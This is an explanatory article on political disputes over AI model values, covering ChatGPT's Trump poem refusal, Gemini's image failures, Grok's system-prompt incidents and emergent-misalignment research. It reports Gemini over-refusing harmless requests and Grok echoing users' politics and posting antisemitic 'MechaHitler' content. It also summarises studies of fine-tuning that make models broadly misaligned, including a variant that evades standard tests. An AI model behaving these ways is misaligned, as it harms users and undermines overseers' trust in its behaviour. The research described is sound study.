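# Political Fights over AI Model Values and Their Effect on Safety Programs

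## Model values, safety programs and the claim to be tested

Political fights over AI model values are disputes among politicians, companies and users about the judgments that AI systems' outputs express about what is good, fair, offensive or worth saying. The term "model values" does not imply that a program believes anything. Most of the fights concern large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing, and the chatbots that companies build on them. The fights began within months of the US company OpenAI releasing its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by late 2026 they had extended to the terms on which the US government buys AI.

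In an early case from February 2023, a widely shared tweet showed ChatGPT refusing to write a poem about the positive attributes of Donald Trump but agreeing to write one about Joe Biden, then president. According to *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023), ChatGPT cited a ban on "partisan, biased or political" content when it refused, while its poem about Biden praised "a leader with a heart so true". Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, called the matter a serious concern.

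Conservative critics suspected that someone at OpenAI had written a rule to stop ChatGPT from talking about Trump. In Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump*, people who worked there said that no rule or training singled him out and that the company's own researchers could not fully explain the refusals. One possible cause was that human raters had marked down incendiary answers of every kind. Much internet writing about Trump is incendiary, so the training may have made ChatGPT associate his name with refusal. Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, reproduced the refusal in mid-April 2023 and found it gone in early May.

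A model's answer can lean to one political side without anyone having chosen the lean, and a company that wants to change the answer must first work out where the lean came from.

### Where values enter a model

Political leanings can enter a model as early as pre-training, when it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the published training text of three open models and used other language models to sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Only about 5 percent of the pre-training documents leaned either way, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.66 to 2.55, depending on the collection. The researchers then gave the models 239 policy statements from European voting-advice tools, in 72 versions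 each, and compared the models' stances with those in the training text on eight issues such as migration and welfare. The correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match, and most models showed the pattern before any further training.

A correlation over eight issues cannot establish that the training text caused the stances, but it fits an incident from February 2024. According to the Daily Dot, Grok, the chatbot Musk promotes as an alternative to "woke" AI, gave one user nearly the same answer as Google's Gemini on whether to misgender someone to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Rival companies with opposed politics train on much of the same internet text. Developers choose this text but do not write it, and changing the selection means training a new model, which takes months. A new selection may also change little, since Ceron and colleagues found very similar political stances across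 collections that different teams had assembled.

The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an already trained model behaves. Two weeks after the poem, OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) described the company's method. Human reviewers rate possible answers under guidelines that the company writes, and the model generalises from those ratings to requests no reviewer has seen. Some guidelines are specific, such as a ban on completing requests for illegal content. Others are loose, such as an instruction to avoid taking positions on controversial topics, and reviewers have to use their own judgment to apply them.

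*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how the values of small open models changed during fine-tuning. It defined a model's value on a topic as the average probabilities that its answers support, oppose or stay neutral on the position in question. To estimate these, the researchers asked 550 questions on 11 topics at many points during training, drew five answers to each, and had another model classify the stance. Developers usually begin fine-tuning with example answers for the model to imitate. The researchers compared two sets of examples, neither of which was assembled to teach a view on immigration. When the examples came from real conversations with an older OpenAI model, the neutral share of one model's answers on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of the training steps. When they came from a set of machine-written task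 instructions, the neutral share hardly changed and support for immigration rose by 0.15.

Training on ratings, which comes after training on examples, changed values less. The preferred and rejected answers in standard data sets tend to take the same stance, so the ratings contain little information about political stance. Even so, one rating method moved answers on climate change by 0.27 towards support, and values shifted when the researchers built pairs that did differ in stance. Raters who steadily mark down angry political text would create similar pairs, which makes the explanation OpenAI's staff offered for the poem more plausible. A developer can repeat fine-tuning in weeks. In the poem's case, outsiders know only that the refusal lasted at least ten weeks after the tweet and was gone after about thirteen, and OpenAI may have removed it by some other means.

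Both kinds of fine-tuning need a statement of what a good answer is. A model specification is a developer's written account of how its models should behave. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow such documents, dates OpenAI's first Model Spec to May 2024 and its first revisions to February and April 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record another revision in August 2026. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest and no customer can override them. They are mostly prohibitions on catastrophic or physical harm and illegal acts, such as helping to build a bomb. System rules rank second, and only OpenAI can set them, though they may vary by product. Instructions from developers who build on the model rank third, followed by instructions from users and then by guidelines that context alone can override.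 Objectivity on political questions is a default that a user may switch off by asking explicitly.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from departments including research, safety, policy and legal approve the final text. Rewriting a paragraph takes little time, but OpenAI writes the document up to three months ahead of what its models do and concedes that training may lag behind it. Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is called a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the document's role in training as crucial, so a change to its wording also needs a training run before it has its full effect.

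A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It requires no training, and the programmer Lucas Hansen told Fortune (2025) that changing it can alter a model's behaviour quickly. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), Musk's AI company, xAI, rewrote Grok's system prompt over the 4 July weekend of 2025. The Decoder lists further changes on 11 and 15 July. Developers also edit the prompts of models already in use. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) is dated 9 November, and Willison (2026) quoted an earlier prompt for the same model in August. In that earlier prompt, Anthropic wrote instructions for discussing a government measure against the company itself, the US export controls that had made it suspend two of its models in June. The prompt directs Claude to give a fair account of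 the controls and to withhold personal opinions, as on any other current political topic. Businesses that build on a model add their own standing instructions, within the limits the developer sets.

Output filters are separate programs that check requests or answers and then block, alter or flag them. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) describes warnings that the company may insert into a conversation when a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, detects a problem such as a possible cyberattack. Fable 5.1 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic supplies to approved organisations without Fable's extra safety measures on dual-use abilities. The developer controls these measures and can change them without changing the model. It can also withdraw a feature. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024)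 describes how Google turned off Gemini's images of people three weeks after launch.

If a politician demands a different answer by next week, the developer can only change the prompt, add a filter or switch off a feature. These changes don't remove the sources of slant in the training data.

### Safety programs

A safety program is organised work by a developer or government to find and reduce harm from AI systems, including research, testing, rules and staff. A large developer's program usually contains:

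- tests for biased or politically slanted answers;
- tests for over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one;
- tests of how a model responds to users who mention suicide or self-harm, and of its handling of child safety;
- tests of whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, and of whether users can break the safeguards against that;
- research on models that pursue the wrong objective;
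- monitoring and enforcement of usage rules after release.

These parts often appear in the same document. In its 2026 report on the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic assessed attempts to break its cybersecurity safeguards alongside bias, user wellbeing and over-refusal. It largely dealt with some of the problems it found with self-harm and child safety by editing the system prompt, which xAI also did to change Grok's politics.

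The word "safety" came to cover both offensive answers and catastrophic misuse partly because developers used it that way. OpenAI filed its February 2023 post on political bias under "Safety" and described better methods for aligning AI with human values as a top priority. Another reason was practical, since the same reviewers, guidelines and training runs that teach a model to refuse help with a crime can also teach it to refuse to write a poem. Raghavan wrote that Google tuned Gemini's image generator to prevent violent and sexually explicit pictures and also to show a range of people when a user had not specified any. A single section on refusals in the Claude Fable 5.1 prompt covers child abuse, explosives, malware, song lyrics and invented quotations from public figures.

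Because of this overlap, someone angry about a lecture on diversity and someone worried about biological weapons may both be talking about a company's safety team, and an order to loosen one set of refusals affects staff and methods that also serve the other. The word "safety" became a liability, and the British and US governments both dropped it from the names of their AI safety institutes in 2025. Developers can limit the overlap. OpenAI handles risks from the most advanced capabilities in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, which in principle lets it revise its political defaults without revisiting its tests for weapons capabilities.

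### The claim in testable form

Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. One view holds that it differs from natural science because people cannot agree on the goal. On this view, alignment has a contested target, meaning that people with the power to change the definition of success disagree about what it should be. A fixed target depends only on facts, not on anyone's values. The structure of a protein is a fixed target. A government can stop funding the research, but an election cannot change which predicted structure is correct. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its account of the Model Spec. It says that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields with objective success criteria, such as mathematics, but that deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" involves value judgments that intelligence alone cannot settle.

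The claim to be tested is that when people disagree about what counts as success, a change of power or a wave of public anger changes what safety programs do.

It is hard to tell whether a political attack caused a company to change course, because the company may have planned the change beforehand. In November 2025, under pressure from the White House, Anthropic announced results on political neutrality, but Fortune (2025) noted the company's statement that it had trained Claude for even-handedness since early 2024. The poem raises a related problem. OpenAI had already instructed reviewers in its guidelines to favour no political group, and it described any bias that still emerged as a bug. If so, public anger exposed a failure to meet OpenAI's existing standard and may have sped up the fix, but it did not change the standard.

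A harder question is whether the dispute over values causes changes in safety programs. These programs test both fixed and contested targets. Whether malicious code runs is nearly a matter of fact, though how much help with such code is too much remains a judgment. Whether a chatbot should write admiring poems about all politicians or none is entirely contested. If the claim is right, a change of government should alter the political tests much more than the tests of code. Equal changes in both would suggest ordinary budget politics, which also affects protein research.

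"Changes what safety programs do" covers three effects, each of which needs its own evidence. A fight redirects a program when effort moves to other questions. The sign is a published list of tests or rules that gains or loses topics while staff and budget hold steady. A fight slows a program when the same work takes longer or shrinks, and the sign is a drop in staff or money for work whose stated purpose has not changed. A fight splits the field when groups work toward incompatible goals or tests, and the sign is that the same answer passes one authority's required test and fails another's. A single episode can have more than one of these effects. For example, staff who spend a month rewriting political guidelines have been redirected, and their other work is delayed.

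### Main events, 2023 to 2026

The US government turned its objections into purchasing conditions with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, and the Pentagon took the later steps. *GSA Seeks Comments on Draft AI Data Safeguarding Clause* (Edwards, 2026) reported the GSA's draft contract language in June. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) described the version the agency issued ahead of formal rulemaking, and *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gave its starting date. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) covered the Pentagon's guidance.

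| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | ChatGPT's refusal to praise Trump in verse spreads online; OpenAI explains how it shapes answers |
| February 2024 | Google pauses Gemini's images of people |
| May 2024 | OpenAI publishes its first Model Spec |
| February 2025 | OpenAI revises the Model Spec; the UK's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
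| July 2025 | xAI rewrites Grok's system prompt, and Grok posts antisemitic remarks |
| 23 July 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14319 |
| November 2025 | Anthropic announces results on political neutrality |
| 21 January 2026 | Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude |
| June 2026 | The GSA invites comments on a draft AI contract clause |
| 19 October 2026 | The GSA's new AI contract language takes effect |
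| October 2026 | The Pentagon issues purchasing guidance on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality |

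## How attempts to change a model's values misfired: Gemini in 2024 and Grok in 2025

Developers have quick ways to try to change the values a model expresses, and two large companies that used them had to disown the results. Google tuned Gemini's image generator to show a wider range of people, and in February 2024 the generator drew a dark-skinned soldier of Nazi Germany. xAI rewrote the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, to make it less deferential to the press, and in July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

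### Gemini's pictures of people

In early February 2024, Google enabled its Gemini chatbot to make pictures of people using Imagen 2, a separate text-to-image model. Such models learn from large collections of pictures and tend to reproduce whoever appears in them most often. Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* reported researchers' observation that many image collections consist mostly of white people, or show most doctors as men. A user who asks such a model for a doctor will mostly get white men unless the developer intervenes.

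Google intervened by, in effect, requiring Gemini to vary the people in its pictures when a request mentioned people without naming a particular group. Raghavan explained that people all over the world use Gemini, and that someone who asks for football players may want to see more than one ethnicity.

A request for a picture of someone walking a dog mentions a person without naming an ethnicity, so the rule applies and Gemini returns dog walkers of several ethnicities, any of whom could fit the request. A request for a German soldier in 1943 also names no ethnicity, so the soldiers vary as well. But the date and the army narrow what the soldier should look like, and the rule had no exception for such cases. This is the first of the two faults that Google acknowledged. In Raghavan's words, the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

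The second fault was over-refusal. Raghavan gave "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of a request Gemini should simply draw. It names a group, so the range rule should not apply. But Gemini often failed to produce images of white people when asked. Raghavan said the model had grown more cautious over time than Google intended and had come to treat harmless requests as sensitive.

The two faults needed separate fixes. Adding an exception for historical scenes would not have made Gemini draw the veterinarian, and making the model less cautious would not have corrected the soldier. But to users who encountered both, the faults looked like a single policy, because Gemini left white people out of historical pictures and also refused explicit requests to draw them.

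How Google put the rule into effect is less certain. Raghavan wrote only of "tuning", which could mean fine-tuning the image model or giving a system prompt to the chatbot in front of it. Users posted screenshots in which Gemini appeared to say that it had added words such as "diverse" to their requests before generating the pictures, though a chatbot's description of its own workings is poor evidence. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher in AI ethics, suggested to the Washington Post that Google might be adding such terms without showing users. That would fit the pictures, since adding "diverse" to a request for German soldiers would produce what people saw. Google neither confirmed nor denied the rewriting in its published explanation.

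The images that spread furthest showed America's Founding Fathers as Black men and a pope as a woman. Conservative commentators accused Google of bias against white people, and Executive Order 14319 later cited the episode. Gemini's text answers were also criticized. Musk shared a screenshot in which Gemini, asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, replied that it was difficult to say. Michigan Public reported that within days Gemini answered the same question by discussing the millions of deaths Stalin was responsible for.

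Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February. Five days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had offended users and shown bias, which he called "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, a better launch process, and stronger evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad outputs before release). In early March Google co-founder Sergey Brin told a hackathon audience that the company had "messed up" the image generation, mostly because it had not tested thoroughly.

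Pichai hoped to relaunch within weeks, but the relaunch took six months. On 28 August 2024 Google announced that pictures of people would return with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first for paying subscribers who used Gemini in English. Google still did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals or any pictures of minors.

Neither Raghavan nor Pichai gave up the aim of showing a range of people. Raghavan apologised for the images of the soldier, but in the same post he defended showing a range of people in images of a dog walker. The memo's promises are about how Google checks a product before release. The company published no list of tests or staff numbers that would show whether safety staff moved from other work to do this.

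### Grok's instructions before May 2025

xAI began from the opposite complaint, that chatbots were too left-wing. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recalls that xAI sold Grok as the most "based" chatbot, a slang term of praise for someone who does not care whom they offend. Grok nevertheless kept giving answers that Musk and his admirers found "woke". The quickest remedy was the system prompt, and the first people to misuse it worked at xAI.

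In February 2025 an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt that shielded particular individuals from criticism. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a post in which Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, explained that the employee had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it. xAI said it kept its prompts visible because users should be able to see what it asked Grok to do.

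A more conspicuous change followed at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. For several hours, Grok's replies on X, Musk's social network, repeatedly mentioned "white genocide", the false claim that white South Africans are the victims of an organised extermination. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) opens with one such reply, to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. Another user received one after asking how many times the television channel HBO had changed its name.

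xAI's statement, which IT-Online printed, blamed an unauthorised modification that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI never released the inserted text. According to Informed Comment (2025), independent researchers got similar replies from a chatbot by placing an instruction in front of each question. The instruction told the model always to regard the claims of white genocide as true and to cite a protest chant. Since this instruction had no condition attached, the model applied it to whatever the user had asked. The experiment cannot recover xAI's wording, but it does show that one careless sentence in a prompt is enough to produce the behaviour.

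xAI restored the previous prompt, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) recorded. It also admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported the company's promise of further checks on employees who edit the prompt. xAI began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review each change.

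### The July 2025 incident

Over the weekend of 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. The published prompts show part of the change. Fortune reported that since May the prompt had warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The new version told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims so long as they were well substantiated. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes 'MechaHitler,' Twitter Becomes X* quoted both lines from the public files and argued that the underlying problem was letting one owner control such a system. An observer quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *No, Grok, No* (2025) noticed that xAI had also deleted lines urging caution about posts on X and web search results.

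Grok's answers soon became openly partisan. When a user asked whether electing more Democrats would be bad, Grok answered yes and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. When another asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and filled films with subversive themes, Grok named Jewish executives. Mowshowitz thought xAI might have intended the first kind of answer, given Musk's views, and found the second much worse.

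xAI updated code that fed instructions to the Grok account on X at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself MechaHitler, attacked people over Jewish surnames and wrote violent sexual fantasies about a named user. Some of the Nazi references were unprompted. xAI paused Grok's text replies that evening and for a time let it answer only with images. The next day Musk attributed the posts to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts".

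A few days later xAI gave a fuller explanation, which Willison (2025) quoted at length. Its engineers had run ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see which removal makes the behaviour stop. They blamed three lines:

- one told Grok that it tells things as they are and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
- another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to reflect them in its response;
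- the last told it to reply as a human would and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, the instructions reinforced each other. Grok read a thread on X before replying to it. If earlier posts were antisemitic, the instruction to match their tone overrode the model's usual refusal to join in. The instruction to write an engaging reply also made hateful replies more likely, and each one became part of the thread that Grok would read next.

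Grok also copies users' tone on nonpolitical subjects. *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of its public exchanges, includes one in which a user swore at Grok while asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water. Grok correctly attributed the movement to heat acting on muscle proteins, but in equally foul language. This habit is merely rude in a conversation about anatomy, but it does real harm in a thread full of antisemitism.

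There are reasons to doubt that the three lines fully explain the incident. Willison pointed out that the line about offending people is missing from the prompt history xAI had published since May. Outsiders therefore could not repeat the ablations, despite the openness xAI had promised after the first incident. Mowshowitz, writing on 9 July, was confident that the published line about politically incorrect claims would not have had such an effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and he suspected that xAI had also fine-tuned the model. xAI disclosed the other lines after he wrote, which answers part of his objection but not all of it, because Musk had spoken of training Grok on "politically incorrect facts" and xAI has published little about its training data.

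Evidence from other versions of Grok supports xAI's account. According to all the reports Mowshowitz had seen, people who used Grok privately, outside the public threads on X, did not encounter this behaviour. If both versions ran on the same model, the difference in behaviour came from the instructions and the threads. Screenshots also call for some caution, because users can hide instructions in a message to Grok and publish only its reply.

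xAI apologised, removed the old code and said it would block hate speech before Grok posted. It was less consistent about the political instructions. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims but now asked for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a temporary rollback after the Hitler posts, new instructions on 11 July against blindly trusting the mainstream media, and a return on 15 July to an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

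The episode also affected Grok 4, which xAI released that same week. Willison reported that when a user asked Grok 4 for its surname, it could search the web, find the MechaHitler jokes and repeat the name. When asked for its opinion on a controversy, the model reasoned that as an AI it had none and searched for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis. In a comment quoted in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the company conceded that the prompt was a stopgap and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

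### How far Grok's political answers moved

The New York Times measured the effect of the prompts by asking Grok 41 political questions through its API, using the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The questions came from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. This method isolates the effect of the prompts from that of any retraining between those dates.

By 11 July xAI's changes had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, mainly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times article quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* describes a steady conservative trend from May, interrupted once, just after the Hitler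 posts. A business version of Grok, which xAI sells without the editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions.

Some of Grok's answers changed soon after Musk complained about them. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and WBUR (2025) reported that the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns. In June, a user objected that Grok had called right-wing violence in America deadlier than left-wing violence, a claim that several studies support, and Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". Under the 16 May prompt, Grok had declined to say which side had been more violent since 2016, but under the 6 July prompt it answered that the data linked the left to more violent incidents.

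In later tests, Grok was less predictable than its rivals and not reliably conservative. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models from -100, most conservative, to +100, most liberal. Seven leaned clearly left, while Grok averaged -7.81, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the average does not differ reliably from zero. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a panel of three other models classified 13.4 percent of Grok 4.1 Fast's answers as conservative, the highest share of any model tested, and 20.4 percent as liberal.

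An average can also hide a change in a model's positions. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) used scripted users who revealed their politics in small talk, asked about abortion and then pressed twice for a direct answer. In February 2026, Grok 3 agreed with users on both sides. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), the positions it took averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 was still agreeing with conservatives, but its average with strongly liberal users had fallen to between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how hard they pressed. If every refusal counts as a neutral 5, the two versions have nearly the same average, 5.10 and 4.72. Timoneda could not tell from outside whether xAI had intended the shift or whether it was a side effect of other training.

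### Emergent misalignment

While Grok was posting about Hitler, some observers pointed to a finding that Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues had reported in February 2025. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on subjects the training didn't cover, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code and not warning the user. They then asked it eight selected questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About a fifth of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers found no such effect when the training requests said that the user wanted insecure code for teaching.

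Insecure code is one of many triggers for emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a score for each answer instead of an example to copy.

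Wang and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity before and after training and found a pattern they called a "toxic persona". Directly strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Their explanation is that the model learned to represent many kinds of character in pre-training, and that training on thousands of harmful answers moves it towards the kind of character who would give them. For the model trained on insecure code, further training on about 200 ordinary good examples was enough to undo the misalignment.

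Research in 2026 added detail to that explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of such patterns and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Strengthening single patterns raised misalignment to as much as 62 percent in previously well-behaved models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the misaligned share of one open model's answers from zero to 40.7 percent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment varies a good deal from question to question.

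Standard test questions can also miss this misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. When code made up 20 percent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. The rate rose to 22.3 percent when a system prompt told it to format its answers as program text, which resembled the training data. GPT-4.1 trained on the "teaching" version of the original experiment, which had seemed harmless, also misbehaved when a question mentioned an educational purpose.

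Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) ran the experiment closest to what xAI was attempting. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, they wrote 200 economics questions and answered each one twice, once from a free-market position and once from the left. The answers were dry, defensible and free of slurs. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on each set, then asked the trained models about other subjects, including crime, the environment and holiday plans. To measure any shift, they used another model to score the political lean of each answer and subtracted the original model's average score from the trained model's. Training on the right-leaning set moved answers to the right on most subjects, and training on the left-leaning set moved them to the left by similar amounts.

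Some answers went much further than the training material. The right-trained model, asked an open question about Black people, attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences. The left-trained model, asked for the best case for violent revolution, argued that redistributing power typically requires violence or a credible threat of it. Graham and colleagues scored such extremity from 0 to 1 on two sets of 85 provocative questions:

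| Model | Questions probing hard-right views | Questions probing hard-left views |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Trained on right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Trained on left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Both trained models became more extreme on both sets, so the training seems to have weakened the model's general resistance to extreme content as well as pushing it in one direction. Training on less political material can have similar effects. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained a model to favour the sports teams of one American region and found that its answers to political questions changed and occasionally became radical.

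Emergent misalignment does not explain Gemini's image failures in 2024 or Grok's behaviour in May 2025. Google's rule about showing a range of people went wrong on the pictures of people it was written to govern, and nobody has shown that it changed how Gemini behaved on unrelated subjects. In Grok's case, an instruction in the prompt directly produced the unwanted text, and restoring the old prompt ended it.

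The July incident resembles emergent misalignment more closely. An attempt to give Grok one political attitude led it to praise Hitler, much as training models to write bad code had in experiments. But the research concerns changes to the model, whereas xAI traced the fault to instructions and said that the underlying model was not the cause. Graham and colleagues also tested instructions, by putting five of the economics answers in the prompt of GPT-4.1 without further training. This reproduced most of the shift on economics but much less of the shift on other subjects, and putting examples of insecure code in the prompt did not produce broad misalignment.

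That result suggests that a prompt alone should not have been enough to turn a well-trained model into an admirer of Hitler, which supports Mowshowitz's suspicion that xAI had also done something to the model itself. The normal behaviour of private Grok is evidence against this, but it is weaker evidence because Dubiński and colleagues showed that a damaged model can seem healthy until the prompt contains the right cue. Grok's original safety training may instead have been weak enough for a prompt to override. Only xAI's training records could settle the matter. On the public evidence, emergent misalignment is only a possible contributor to the July incident.

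### Engineering faults and disputed goals

These episodes may have been ordinary engineering failures that could happen with any goal, or they may have happened because people disagree about what the models should say. An engineering failure should look wrong to everyone, including the people who set the goal, and a proper repair should last. If the cause is a disputed goal, some people will defend the output, and the model's answers will keep changing after the repair.

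Gemini's picture of the soldier was an engineering failure by this standard. Google did not defend it, and the missing exception is a familiar mistake. Spelling checkers make it when they "correct" people's surnames, which no political camp favours. Brin's complaint about thin testing and the commercial pressure on Google to catch up with OpenAI also suggest an engineering failure.

Better testing cannot settle which people a model should show when asked for a dog walker. Reasonable people disagree about whether the pictures should match the photographs the model learned from, the population of the user's country, or that of the world. This dispute may also have affected what Google tested for. Earlier image generators had embarrassed their makers by showing too few kinds of people, and a company worried about that failure has less reason to check for the opposite one. This is an inference,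 since Google has not published its pre-launch tests.

The May incident can also be explained largely without politics. The employee evidently had a political purpose, but Grok brought up South African farmers in a reply about baseball because the instruction didn't limit when to apply it. Among recent failures of control over language models, Graham and colleagues list one with no political motive, an OpenAI model that kept mentioning goblins.

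The July incident is harder to classify. xAI called the Hitler posts horrific, so by the first test they were a fault, and the instruction to match the tone of a thread could have caused trouble under any political aim. The laboratory results fit this reading. Bad car advice and insecure code aren't political, yet training a model on them makes it behave badly in other areas, and training on left-leaning economics produced extreme answers as readily as training on right-leaning economics. A model learns views in the combinations people express, so a developer who tries to change one view tends to change related ones too. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought a developer could avoid this with thousands of carefully written examples of good answers to touchy questions, which would make the problem one of skill and patience.

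xAI's way of working left little room for patience. Someone complained about an answer on X, Musk agreed in public, and a new instruction followed, sometimes within days. xAI changed what it asked of Grok at least four times between 6 and 15 July. Its engineers could test for praise of Hitler, because everyone at the company agreed that this was wrong. They could hardly have a settled test for how far right an answer about Democrats should go while the owner was still revising his wishes in public. The disputed goal did not write the faulty line about tone, but it helps to explain why xAI was rewriting the prompt so often and in such a hurry.

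In July 2026, after the repairs, Grok 4.3 condemned Nazism in every one of Timoneda's conversations on the subject, whether or not the user had expressed sympathy for it, and did not change its position under pressure. It was less consistent on abortion and climate change. Its answers to liberal users about abortion had shifted since the February version, and its answers about climate change varied with the user's views, even though the scientific evidence does not depend on who is asking. When Grok had no information about the user, its answers averaged 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus. The average fell to 6.78 with strongly sceptical users, and roughly a quarter of its answers to sceptics called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Four of the other five systems gave sceptics and believers almost identical answers.

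## How political slant is measured, and why the results conflict

Grok took different positions with Timoneda's scripted users depending on the politics they revealed, and different tests of a single model can produce results that differ just as widely. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), published in the Washington Post in June, reported that 80 percent of the answers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave to a set of political questions contained only left-leaning arguments. A month earlier, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had tested the same model with matching requests from opposed political sides. The model scored 90 percent for even-handedness, which means giving both requests help of equal quality.

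An invented example shows how both results can be right. Suppose a tester asks a model about ten political topics. The model argues only the left's case on six and gives both sides on four. The tester reports a strong slant, since 60 percent of the answers are purely left-wing and none are purely right-wing. A second tester asks the model to write two essays on each topic, one for each side. It helps both sides equally on nine of the ten topics, so this tester calls it 90 percent even-handed. A third tester, who accepts only "agree" or "disagree", may find the model left-wing on nine topics, if it picks the left's answer on the first six and on three of the other four.

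Researchers have built tests for what a model says unprompted, what it will write on request, and which option it picks when it has to choose. These are separate behaviours of the same model.

### Fixed questionnaires

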